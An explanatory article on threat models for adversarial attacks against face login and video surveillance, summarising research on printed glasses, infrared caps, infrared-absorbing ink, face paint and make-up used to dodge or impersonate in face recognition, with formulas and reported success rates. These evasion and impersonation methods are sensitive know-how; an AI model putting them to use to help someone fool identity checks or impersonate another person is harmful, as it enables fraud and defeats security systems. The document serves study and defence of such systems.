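# How much of the input an attacker must control: threat models for face login and video surveillance

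## What a threat model says about control over the input

Face recognition automatically compares a face in an image with stored records of known faces. Phones and laptops use it to unlock for their owners. Windows Hello, the sign-in feature of Microsoft's Windows, offers it on laptops with a suitable camera. Police forces, shops and building managers run it on camera footage to look for particular people. Many surveillance systems also use a person detector, a model that marks where people are in an image without identifying them. Almost all of these systems use neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of example images.

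Attackers can cause errors in the neural networks used in face login and video surveillance. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two research groups independently found an effective way in 2013 to compute changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Researchers have since fooled face recognition with printed glasses, hidden people from detectors with patterned clothing and fed false images into login systems. Each attack required control over some part of the input, and attackers differ greatly in what they control. For example, a person walking past a street camera can choose a hat but doesn't control the wall behind them, the camera's lens or its cable.

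### Goal, knowledge and action space

Security analysts write these limits into a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and they judge a system's security against it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that success rates for attacks in general mean little without a threat model. For example, two attacks that each work nine times in ten pose different dangers if one requires the attacker to rewrite every pixel and the other requires the attacker to wear a sticker.

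People who attack face recognition usually want either to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) treats impersonation as the face-recognition version of a targeted attack, which needs one chosen wrong answer, and dodging as the version of an untargeted attack, for which any wrong answer will do. Dodging doesn't help a laptop thief, because the laptop stays locked unless the face matches, but it suits someone on a police watchlist, who doesn't need to resemble anyone in particular.

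Attackers have full knowledge of the model in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues explain that analysts study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker may still be able to query the model, that is, submit inputs and observe the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A login that requires a PIN after a few failures doesn't allow that many tries, and a street camera returns no answer to the person walking past. An attacker without queries has to prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This may be less of a handicap for an attacker who knows about the training data or process. In *SoK*, a review of what attackers in published work knew about the model, its data, its training and its defences, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that such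 information can make up for much of the missing information about the model.

The action space is the set of inputs an attacker is able and willing to produce. It does not depend on what the attacker knows, so someone who has the complete model file may still control nothing in the scene except their own glasses. Willingness matters as much as ability. A burglar could wear a rubber mask to a guarded door, but will not do so because the guard would notice.

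An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it is a small change to an existing input. This broad definition comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique by researchers at Google Brain and Princeton. Many papers use the term only for slight changes to an image that the model had handled correctly.

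### From the scene to the decision

An image passes through several steps before a system accepts or rejects a face, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. The first step is the scene, which consists of the person, the background and the light. Many face-login and night cameras supply part of the light themselves, in the near-infrared, just beyond visible red. The lens focuses the light on a sensor, which turns it into pixel values. These travel as a data stream, over a few centimetres of cable in a laptop lid or over a network from a lamp post to a server. Software finds the face, crops the image around it and scales the crop to a standard size. The model converts the crop into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with a template, the stored numerical record of an enrolled face, and registers a match if the two are similar enough.

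Login systems usually add anti-spoofing, which checks that the camera sees a live person and not a photograph, screen or mask. A person detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a confidence score, and uses no template. Because it processes the whole frame, its input can include a poster on the wall behind someone, whereas a face-recognition model receives an image with most of that wall cropped out.

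The table shows who can normally alter the input at each stage in two cases: a thief alone with a laptop and a pedestrian under a street camera.

| Stage | Laptop login | Street camera |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The thief, who can also hold up any photograph, screen or mask | The pedestrian, within what the street tolerates |
| Background | The thief, who picks the room | The owner of the street and other passers-by |
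| Light | The thief, apart from the light the camera emits | Sun, street lamps and the camera's own lamp |
| Lens and sensor | The thief from outside; from inside, anyone who opens the case | Maintenance staff; a pedestrian only with a ladder |
| Data stream | The operating system and, in some designs, any device plugged into the machine | The operator's staff, or an intruder on the network |
| Cropping and model | The software maker and the machine's administrator | The vendor and the operator |
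| Template and decision | The machine's administrator | The operator, who keeps the watchlist |

A presentation attack targets the stages in the table before the lens by showing a false face or object to a genuine camera. An injection attack targets the later stages by feeding false image data into the system behind the lens, so no genuine camera sees the scene. The laptop thief can mount any presentation attack they can build, in private and at leisure, and having the machine also makes the data stream easier to reach, whereas the pedestrian controls roughly one stage in the table.

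### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues wrote their critique because well over fifty papers on defences had assumed nearly the same attacker, one who receives an image at random and may alter it only slightly. They asked which real criminals are in that position, and sorted the possibilities into five action spaces, from the tightest to the loosest:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a starting image and may change it only in ways that no human can detect.
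- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker receives a starting image and may change it as visibly as they like, so long as its content survives. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that match past the copyright filter, and paying viewers put up with odd cropping.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may build any input from scratch, provided that a human would take it for a real one. A disguised face at a guarded entrance falls here.
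- Content-constrained input. Any input will do if it carries a certain payload. Spam has to contain its advertisement and malware has to run, but neither needs to resemble an earlier message or program.
- Unconstrained input. The attacker may present anything at all, as a thief can to a stolen phone.

Content preservation is easy to confuse with a content constraint. Content preservation requires a picture of a particular cat to remain a picture of that cat, whereas a content constraint allows a picture of any cat.

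What counts as non-suspicious changes with time and place. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods that stop systems from recognising a face, connects a group of mask-based attacks with the COVID-19 pandemic, which made covered faces ordinary, and describes medical bandages as another cover that raises no suspicion. Fenaux and Kerschbaum try to capture this dependence on setting with the distinguisher, a concept from cryptography. The distinguisher is a test $D$ that outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as attacks and 0 for those it classifies as honest, and it represents all the means of detection that the attacked system has. An attack is perfectly indistinguishable in a given setting if $D$ outputs 1 equally often for attacks and for honest inputs. At an unattended laptop, $D$ consists only of the anti-spoofing checks, while on a busy street it would include any guards and bystanders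 who are looking.

Only the first two spaces have a starting point, and for faces it is often unclear what that point would be. It could be the bare face of a person wearing make-up, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that the bare face matters to security only if the defender saw it before the disguise went on. If nobody did, the attacker loses nothing by looking very different from it. For dodging, a large difference even helps, because a wanted person wants to look unlike their template. A group of banned people has even more freedom, since it can send in whichever member the system recognises least reliably.

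Physics and the attacker's tools also limit the input, but the action spaces cover only the restrictions set by observers and the attacker's purpose. Gilmer and colleagues class the stolen phone as an unconstrained case even though the thief has to present real objects to a real sensor. Either kind of limit can apply without the other. A thief alone in a room has no observer to fool but cannot make a sheet of paper produce the depth readings of a head. An intruder in a camera network can set any pixel to any value but may have to keep the picture plausible for a guard watching the screens.

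### The small-perturbation problem and the mask

The attacker of the standard defence papers solves a problem that fits on one line:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\; y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its true label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the loss while keeping the size of the change, its norm, within a budget $\epsilon$. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the geometric distance between the original and altered images, and $\ell_0$ counts the altered pixels. For impersonation, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed with the chosen person's label.

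Defenders turn the same expression around. *Elytra* (2025), a paper on hardening vision systems, follows earlier work by Madry and colleagues in stating the contest as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\; X + \delta,\; Y)\Big]$$

The defender picks the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the average loss stays low even after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. The set of allowed changes, $S$, contains all the assumptions about the attacker's power. If $S$ is wrong for the system in question, a defender who keeps this loss low has protected the system against a different attacker from the one it faces.

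The usual choice of $S$, a small ball around the image, suits face login and surveillance poorly because it doesn't match human perception well. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change in any of these norms, and that two images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can look very different from each other. They also defeated a leading defence for handwritten digits, built to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel, by altering only the background.

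The other weakness is that the attacker must be able to alter every pixel to spread a faint change over the whole frame. In practice, this requires access to the system behind the lens, because a pedestrian cannot add a faint pattern to the pavement, the sky and the other pedestrians at once. *Elytra* explicitly assumes injection into the digital pipeline.

For an attacker in front of the lens, a formula with a mask fits better:

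$$x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d$$

The mask $m$ has one entry per pixel, equal to 1 where the attacker controls the image and 0 where they do not, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The attacker's design $d$ therefore replaces the original scene $x$ only where $m$ is 1. Circumstances fix $m$, and the attacker chooses $d$ to maximise $L(x', y)$. No budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change the pixels inside the region, but the pixels outside it stay the same. An adversarial patch is such a design, a visible pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that an attacker computes to make a model err.

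*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that the eyeglass frames in Sharif and colleagues' 2016 experiments covered about 6.5 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel face image, or about 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. The rest of the image was unchanged.

The mask $m$ expresses the stages in the table numerically. For a pedestrian, it covers clothes and accessories. For a thief in a room of their own, it covers nearly the whole frame, and for an intruder in the data stream it equals 1 everywhere. The formula does not include the limit on $d$, which must consist of colours and materials that exist and that the sensor records as intended. It also does not account for movement by the person or the camera, which shifts, shrinks and tilts the region that $m$ marks.

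### Why a physical attack must work on average

An injected image reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. A printed pattern first passes through air, lens and sensor, and the attacker does not know the camera angle, distance or lighting beforehand. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that many early adversarial images stopped working after minor transformations, and that some researchers concluded physical attacks were not feasible and no cause for concern.

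Athalye and colleagues answered that conclusion in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker no longer optimises against a single image. They choose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of brightness, and look for the design that does best on average over all of them:

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x'),\; y)\big]$$

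The original version is targeted. It also limits the average visible difference between the attack and the original after both are transformed, so the comparison is between what the classifier receives in each case rather than between the printed files. The team later 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier from a range of viewpoints. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits this work with opening up research on physical attacks in general.

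The method has a price. A design that has to work under many conditions can exploit fewer peculiarities of any one of them, and it protects the attacker only within the range that $T$ covers. If $T$ consists of flat image operations, that range can be misleading. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, showed how much. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions, placed a fixed patch in each and moved a virtual camera around it. They describe the result as an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the attack succeeds:

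$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is one combination of camera direction, position, distance and lens settings, $\Theta$ is the set of all combinations under study, and $S(\theta)$ equals 1 if the patch works with that combination.

The reconstructions agreed with physical photographs of seven scenes on attack success 99.30 per cent of the time. The usual shortcut of pasting a transformed patch into a flat picture agreed 93.54 per cent of the time, but its errors were concentrated in close views from a steep angle, where it could predict high success for a patch that almost never worked. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that worked in the view the attacker had designed them for often failed outside a narrow range of views. These tests concerned image classifiers and object detectors, so the percentages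 do not carry over to face recognition, but the dependence on viewpoint does.

An average also means something different at a login than on a street. Someone trying to unlock a laptop needs only one frame to get through, and can shift their head or the lamp until one does. They also set the distance and the angle, so their $T$ is narrow. Someone who wants to cross a square unrecognised needs the attack to work in nearly every usable frame, over distances and angles that the camera's installer chose. An attack that works in half of all conditions might be excellent for unlocking the laptop and close to useless for crossing the square.

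### The missing case for indistinguishability

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but could not find a compelling example. They granted that subtlety often helps, since it gives the attacker deniability and may delay discovery. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image, so a defence that ignores those options protects little.

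In most of the examples, an attacker has an easier option that involves no machine learning. The most popular example in the field is a stop sign subtly altered to deceive a self-driving car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which would work every time and in any weather. Similarly, a number plate that tricks a camera's software into misreading it still leaves a clear photograph for a human reviewer, so a driver who wants to avoid fines would rather obscure the plate from both people and software.

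Fenaux and Kerschbaum observed in 2024 that researchers had since begun to study non-suspicious and content-constrained attacks, but judged that the earlier complaint about abstract scenarios with no link to a specific security problem "still partially holds".

The critique's second argument concerns test error. Before deployment, developers measure how often a model errs on a test set, a sample of ordinary images that it was not trained on. Gilmer and colleagues propose the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits a randomly drawn image unchanged and hopes that the model misclassifies it. If the model errs on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and an attacker who may draw 100 independent inputs finds at least one error with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Every defence that the paper surveyed was open to this attack. In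 making models resist small changes, many defences had also raised the error rate on ordinary images, which left those models more vulnerable to the attack than a model with no defence. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that analysts should assume worse test error means worse security.

They supported this with a result on an artificial data set with very many dimensions. On that data set, a model could err on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs, yet a sufficiently powerful attacker still reliably found errors close to ordinary inputs. No one had shown that test error and nearby errors are linked this tightly for real images.

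One of the paper's five authors, Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start research on small perturbations, disagreed in a subsection of his own. He holds that the quantity of errors is usually irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it, and use it against many different models. His extreme example is a simple attack, which he and colleagues had published, that produces a single altered version of each image. Together these versions occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, so random sampling would never find them, yet nearly every one fools an undefended model.

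Goodfellow would settle the trade-off by estimating the conditions of actual use. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A defence raises the error on ordinary inputs by $\Delta c$ and lowers the error under attack by $\Delta r$. Total error then falls only if

$$a > \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta r}$$

The paper reproduces a comparison of this kind in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers of the specified type were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Another defence was not the best choice at any level of attack.

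For face login, the two positions address different intruders. Test error measures the risk from a thief who holds a stolen laptop up to their own face, and a system that wrongly accepts one stranger in a million is safe from nearly all such thieves. Test error doesn't measure the risk from a photograph that works every time, because the test set contains no photographs of photographs. Goodfellow's criterion is more useful for that attack. His break-even share is harder to apply, because attacks make up a tiny fraction of unlock attempts and a single false acceptance can do far more harm than many false refusals. Gilmer and colleagues say that the weight given to each kind of error should depend on the setting.

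### How official taxonomies describe capability

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities in the 2025 NIST taxonomy: control of training data, control of the model, control of testing data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a limit on control over the labels of training images. They classify the attacker's knowledge separately, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Nearly everything that happens in front of a camera falls under control of testing data, which NIST describes as the ability to add perturbations to samples once the model is in use. This category does not distinguish between a pair of glasses, a repainted wall and a false video feed. Replacing a stored template does not clearly fit any of the six capabilities, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

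MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacker behaviour that comes closer to the stages in the table. Its July 2026 edition defines access to a model as a range, from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical environment where the system collects its data. According to the entry *Physical Environment Access*, an attacker with this access can influence the model by modifying data during collection. Other entries cover *Full AI Model Access*, which lets an attacker prepare and test an attack offline, where nobody is likely to notice, and indirect access through an *AI-Enabled Product or Service*. ATLAS puts knowledge and control on a single scale, which NIST does not do. Neither scheme measures how much of the picture the attacker can change.

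Academic surveys have begun to describe attackers' capabilities in more detail. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how a scene will develop, specifies an attacker's capability by factors including read or write permission, size of change, number of queries, physical realisability and duration. It also classes any study that tries one fixed change against one fixed defence as a non-adaptive attack, which cannot show robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

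The NIST taxonomy still describes adversarial examples as inputs similar to an original sample, but its own account of attacks on identity checks fits the wider definition better. In the second half of 2020, the American verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for state workforce agencies. The attackers were after unemployment benefit, and they wore masks, played deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of other people. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get false driving licences through the same service as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud.

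## Glasses, make-up and hidden lights against face recognition

Many attackers can change only their own appearance, for example by wearing a wig. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 papers on physical attacks, published from 2016 to 2024. Researchers have repeatedly borrowed from, competed with or criticised a 2016 experiment with printed glasses.

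### The printed glasses of 2016

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues studied what an attacker could achieve by controlling only their own appearance. The attacker arrives after the system has been trained and cannot tamper with the training images. The attacker also cannot control how the scene becomes a digital image, which varies with lighting, pose and distance. However, the team assumed that the attacker has much greater knowledge of the system, with white-box access.

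The attack also had to be inconspicuous, both to people at the scene and to anyone watching the camera feed. At least a casual investigation would then fail to uncover it, and the attacker could blame chance if, for example, a shop's cameras failed to recognise them.

In the first tests, the team edited photographs digitally and fed them to three neural networks, one trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities and two smaller ones trained to recognize 143 and 10 people. When the simulated attacker could alter any pixel of the face, dodging and impersonation both worked every time against the largest network. But these changes averaged only 1.7 per pixel, too faint to reproduce on skin, since printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel.

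Glasses solve this problem by concentrating a strong change inside the frames. In digital tests, dodging with the frames still worked every time against all three networks. Impersonation succeeded in 91.67 per cent of attempts against the largest network and in every attempt against the other two. The team suspected that some attempts failed because, in a network with so many identities, other people's faces sometimes lie "between" the attacker and the target.

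For glasses that someone would really wear, the team looked for the pattern $r$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{r}\;\Big(\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\; c_t) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, $c_t$ is the person to impersonate and $L$ is the loss. The first term therefore rewards a pattern that works across many photographs. $TV$, the total variation, penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to record accurately. $NPS$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the two penalties. For dodging, the first term instead rewards a low probability for the attacker's own identity.

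Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames in front of a camera. They tested the two smaller networks, which they had trained to recognise their own faces, because someone a network has never seen cannot meaningfully dodge recognition. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also passed a threshold, as an operator would normally require.

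| Wearer | People known to network | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97.22% | The 24-year-old male wearer | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
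| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was clearly easier than impersonation, which depended heavily on the pairing of attacker and target. The threshold widened the differences between pairings. Sharif and colleagues remark that success in one photograph out of six may be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. If attempts were independent, five of them would give about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. But with the threshold in place, the two weak pairings produced no successes, so repeating the attempt under the same conditions would probably not have helped. The threshold for the ten-person network still accepted the right person 92.31 per cent of the time, so an operator could reasonably use it.

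The 24-year-old man needed larger frames, covering 10 per cent of the image instead of about 6.5, for both of his attacks on the ten-person network. With the standard frames, none of his dodging photographs fooled it. The team guessed that he had been the only person wearing glasses in the part of the training data drawn from the laboratory and the celebrities, and that the network had therefore learned to associate glasses with him. An attacker who knows only that the target system is a face recogniser could not anticipate this.

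The test conditions also helped the attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for access control inside a building, but not for a street, where the attacker may control neither the light nor the distance. They did not test whether onlookers found the glasses odd. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the same four researchers argued that such attacks are more dangerous than earlier work had shown, even when the attacker controls only their own appearance.

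### Light and ink that people cannot see

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) considered printed glasses too conspicuous. In *Invisible Mask*, they put infrared lights on a cap and shone them onto the wearer's face. People nearby see an ordinary cap, while many camera sensors record the infrared as pale purple spots. The attack therefore requires a camera that lets infrared through. Every laptop and phone camera the team tried did so, and many surveillance cameras need infrared to see at night, so they can't simply filter it out at the lens.

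The attacker cannot access the camera or the computer behind it. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model, arguing that developers often build well-known, pre-trained models into their products. To impersonate someone, the attacker also needs a photograph of that person.

Unlike the networks in the glasses experiment, which chose one name from a fixed list, the system in this study compares pairs of faces. Two images count as the same person if the distance $J$ between the lists of numbers that the model $f$ produces for them is below a threshold $\tau$. With $x$ for the attacker's face, $r$ for the light on it and $y$ for the victim's photograph, the two goals are

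$$J(f(x + r),\, f(x)) > \tau \quad \text{(dodging)}, \qquad J(f(x + r),\, f(y)) < \tau \quad \text{(impersonation)}$$

The team found an easier way to dodge recognition than increasing the distance. With enough infrared light, the software couldn't locate the eyes, mouth and other landmarks, so it never passed a face to the recognition model. In a five-second clip of the wearer turning his head, the software found no face in any frame.

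Impersonation took more work. The wearer adjusted the lights for up to ten minutes while a program showed the current distance to the victim's photograph. He tried four victims, whom the team had drawn at random from faces already close to matching his own. In a larger digital study, which used three attackers' photographs and simulated spots, success depended strongly on this initial resemblance. With the threshold at 1.242, the search found a workable design for 73 to 76 per cent of victims who started at a distance below 1.4, 47 to 48 per cent of those between 1.4 and 1.55, and 14 to 19 per cent of those between 1.55 and 1.7. The team excluded victims beyond 1.7. The team's headline success rate of "over 70%" thus describes victims who already resembled the attacker. A gang could exploit this by sending whichever member looks most like the victim.

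The attack has two further limits outside the laboratory. Bystanders cannot see the light, but anyone watching the camera feed would see the spots, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the police search footage with software instead of viewing it. The light may also be harmful. The team estimated its intensity on the skin at 50 per cent above sunlight. For that reason they did not recruit a large group of volunteers, and they gave the wearer a five-minute break after each minute of exposure. They concede that some attackers may not dare to use it.

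Cameras for near-infrared face recognition filter out most other light, so ordinary make-up and room lighting matter much less, and most attacks designed for visible-light cameras stop working. Cohen and Sharif showed in 2023 that printed glasses could still fool near-infrared models, but they assumed white-box access, and their glasses looked strange in normal light.

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, replaced the glasses with a transparent ink that absorbs infrared. The face looks unmarked to bystanders, but the camera records dark patches on the skin. The attacker can choose the patches' position and shape without access to the model's internals, but needs its predicted names and confidence scores for potentially several thousand trial images, which a laptop login doesn't provide. The attack also assumes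 a particular infrared wavelength, and the team expects its results to vary on cameras that use another.

Volunteers wearing the ink or the glasses turned their heads through a range of poses on video. Averaged over four models, the system misidentified them in about 82 per cent of frames with the ink and 64 per cent with the 2023 glasses. Ink applied at random worked in about 46 per cent. Results varied widely between models. On one model, random ink succeeded in 91 per cent of frames, so almost any dark patch would have made it fail. The 2023 glasses did better than the new ink method on two of the four models and far worse on the other two.

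These results are much stronger for dodging than for impersonation. In digital tests on three sets of photographs, Xie and colleagues' figures average about 79 per cent for dodging and 52 per cent for impersonation. (Their text gives 65.45 per cent for dodging, which appears to be the average of both goals.) For impersonation with real ink, they report that the model's confidence in the true identity fell, but not how often it matched the attacker to the intended victim, as it would have to for a thief to log in to someone else's laptop.

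### The guarded entrance

Both the cap and the ink are designed partly to deceive onlookers. Whether an attacker needs to do this depends on who is present, as Gilmer and colleagues illustrate with a scenario. A group of people is banned from an area and wants to get any one member inside. Cameras throughout the area search for the members' faces. Guards patrol the area and watch the entrances, but do not know the banned faces. They make sure that every visitor's face is visible and look out for suspicious behaviour.

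The group can choose any member and any disguise, such as make-up, a false nose or padding in the cheeks, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Without guards, the disguise doesn't have to look real, and a member could walk in with a scarf over their face unless the system refused to admit anyone it could not identify.

Impersonation at a guarded checkpoint is harder, because the attacker must pass as a particular person on the list of those allowed in. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker would then prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the model, to glasses that fool only the model. Because face recognition makes mistakes, the guard may have instructions to compare the visitor with the photograph the system returns. In the glasses experiment, the ten-person network mistook a 41-year-old man for the actress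 Milla Jovovich in most of his photographs, but a guard looking at her picture would not. If the guard doesn't make this comparison, the attacker only needs to look like an ordinary visitor.

Sharif and colleagues put the cost of printing a pair of glasses at 22 US cents, which is certainly less than the cost of a convincing prosthetic of another person's face. But the attacker also needs the target model or a good substitute for it, and obtaining the model may well be an obstacle. Computing one design took over four hours on the team's laptop, which would not stop a determined intruder.

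A better reply, at least for dodging, is that the glasses are deniable. Someone caught in odd glasses can offer an innocent explanation, unlike someone caught in a prosthetic face. A dodger also avoids the comparison that defeats an impersonator, because the system reports no match with the list of banned people and so gives the guard no reason to look twice. This reply depends on the glasses looking innocent, which the 2016 experiment did not test.

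There may also be no guard, as in the first impersonation example that Sharif and colleagues give, where an attacker disguises their face to open somebody else's laptop or phone. The prosthetic then loses its advantage over the glasses. But a thief working in private can also hold up a photograph or wear a rubber mask, so the glasses lose their advantage over these cruder methods. Anti-spoofing checks could still favour the glasses. Sharif and colleagues expected such checks to stop most photographs and masks, and a live person in printed frames might pass them. Their experiment included no anti-spoofing, so this advantage remained a conjecture.

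The prosthetic argument therefore holds for an impersonator who faces an attentive guard. It is weaker at an unattended device, and very weak for someone who only wants to avoid a match.

### People who avoid identification in public

A protester who wants to stay out of a face-recognition database also wants only to avoid a match, but controls even less than the banned visitor. They do not know which camera will photograph them, from what angle, or which model will process the picture. Much privacy software alters photographs before the user posts them, so it does not help when a stranger takes the picture.

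Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, designed face paint to counter face recognition. They looked for simple patterns that would work on any face, so that users would not have to compute their own, and selected those that were most effective across several models. A painter could apply one in five to ten minutes.

The team tested the patterns on 20 people, photographing them in five poses and at two distances, for a total of 1,120 pictures. Ten face-recognition models then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Their average accuracy was 0.995 without paint, 0.949 with a random pattern, and 0.828 with the best pattern restricted to certain colours. Even the best unrestricted pattern lowered it only to 0.802.

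In simulation, where the team used an image generator to add the unrestricted pattern to existing photographs, average accuracy fell to 0.262. Most of that effect disappeared on real skin, although the simulation predicted fairly well which patterns would work best. The effect also depended on the type of model. With real paint, accuracy fell to 0.487 for one version of FaceNet, a model design that Google published in 2015. It stayed above 0.9 for all three models based on transformers, a newer type of network, so an operator with a recent model would lose little accuracy.

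*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) tested natural-looking make-up designs computed to evade face recognition. Participants walked past two cameras in a mock surveillance system whose model the attacker could not access. The system recognised them in 47.57 per cent of frames without make-up, 33.73 per cent with random make-up and only 1.22 per cent with the computed design.

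How well each system recognised bare faces explains much of the difference. The 2021 system missed people in more than half of the frames even without make-up, so a small additional effect was enough to hide them. The 2026 team used sharp photographs in consistent light, which made faces easier to recognise and harder to disguise with paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect their paint to work better in searches of very large databases, where many more faces are similar to one another, but they did not test this.

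A low recognition rate per frame also does not guarantee that someone stays unrecognised. If frames were independent and one match were enough to raise an alarm, a person recognised in 1.22 per cent of frames would have a 71 per cent chance of being matched at least once in 100 frames. But successive frames are very similar, and Guetta and colleagues judged 1.22 per cent to be below any reasonable alarm threshold. With the 2026 paint, under the same assumptions, the average model would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of at least one match in five photographs.

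Natural make-up could get past the guards in Gilmer and colleagues' scenario but a boldly painted face could not, though it would stand out less at a demonstration. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is simpler and protects better in most situations. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to provide complete anonymity.

### White-box access, anti-spoofing and commercial systems

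Much of this evidence comes from experiments that gave the attacker access to the model and left out anti-spoofing. Both choices favour the attack, so it may work less well when the attacker lacks the model or the system checks for spoofing.

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the first of these advantages by attacking five publicly available systems while varying what the attacker knew: nothing, the training data, the network's architecture, or both. An attacker without full knowledge worked from a substitute system. Knowing the architecture helped significantly more than knowing the training data. This supports Zhou and colleagues' concern about products built on well-known models, whose architecture anyone can look up.

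The small networks in the 2016 glasses experiment were closed-set systems, which assign every face to someone in their training data. Phones and border gates need open-set systems, which use templates and can handle people who were not in the training data. In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues found open-set systems more vulnerable, so testing on closed-set systems probably did not make the 2016 attack look stronger than it was. However, the glasses, stickers and face masks in FACESEC were only digital overlays. Tong and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how well a system would resist real objects, and the gap between simulated and real face paint shows how loose such a bound can be.

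In 2016, Sharif and colleagues also fooled Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internals they could not see. They trained it on ten people, then digitally added glasses to photographs and used the confidence scores it returned to improve the design. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target, well below the 50,000 free queries the service allowed each month. Nobody wore these glasses, and the attack relied on confidence scores, which a locked phone does not return.

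*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes another experiment, in which researchers projected patterns of light onto the faces of 50 people. They showed that two open-source systems and one commercial system were vulnerable, in both white-box and black-box settings. This is a much larger group than the three authors who wore the glasses. The attacker had to align the projection with the right part of the face, so this method requires some control over the surroundings as well as over appearance.

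Wang and colleagues cite 26 laboratory studies, in which researchers photograph a disguised person and pass the image to a model or an online service, but only four studies that test a whole device with its own camera. The four include attempts on phones such as the iPhone 11 and Samsung Galaxy S10 and on the payment app Alipay. An image sent to an online service bypasses any checks a phone performs with its own sensors, so an attack that works on the service may not work on the phone.

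In the 2026 face-paint study, several participants reported that Face ID, Apple's face login, would not unlock their own phones while they wore a pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Apple sets a strict threshold because a false acceptance is a serious failure. If so, the refusals are weak evidence about street cameras, where an operator searching for a suspect may accept weaker matches. They are also no evidence that face paint enables impersonation, since a phone that rejects its owner won't necessarily accept a thief. Anti-spoofing checks, rather than face recognition, could also have caused the refusals.

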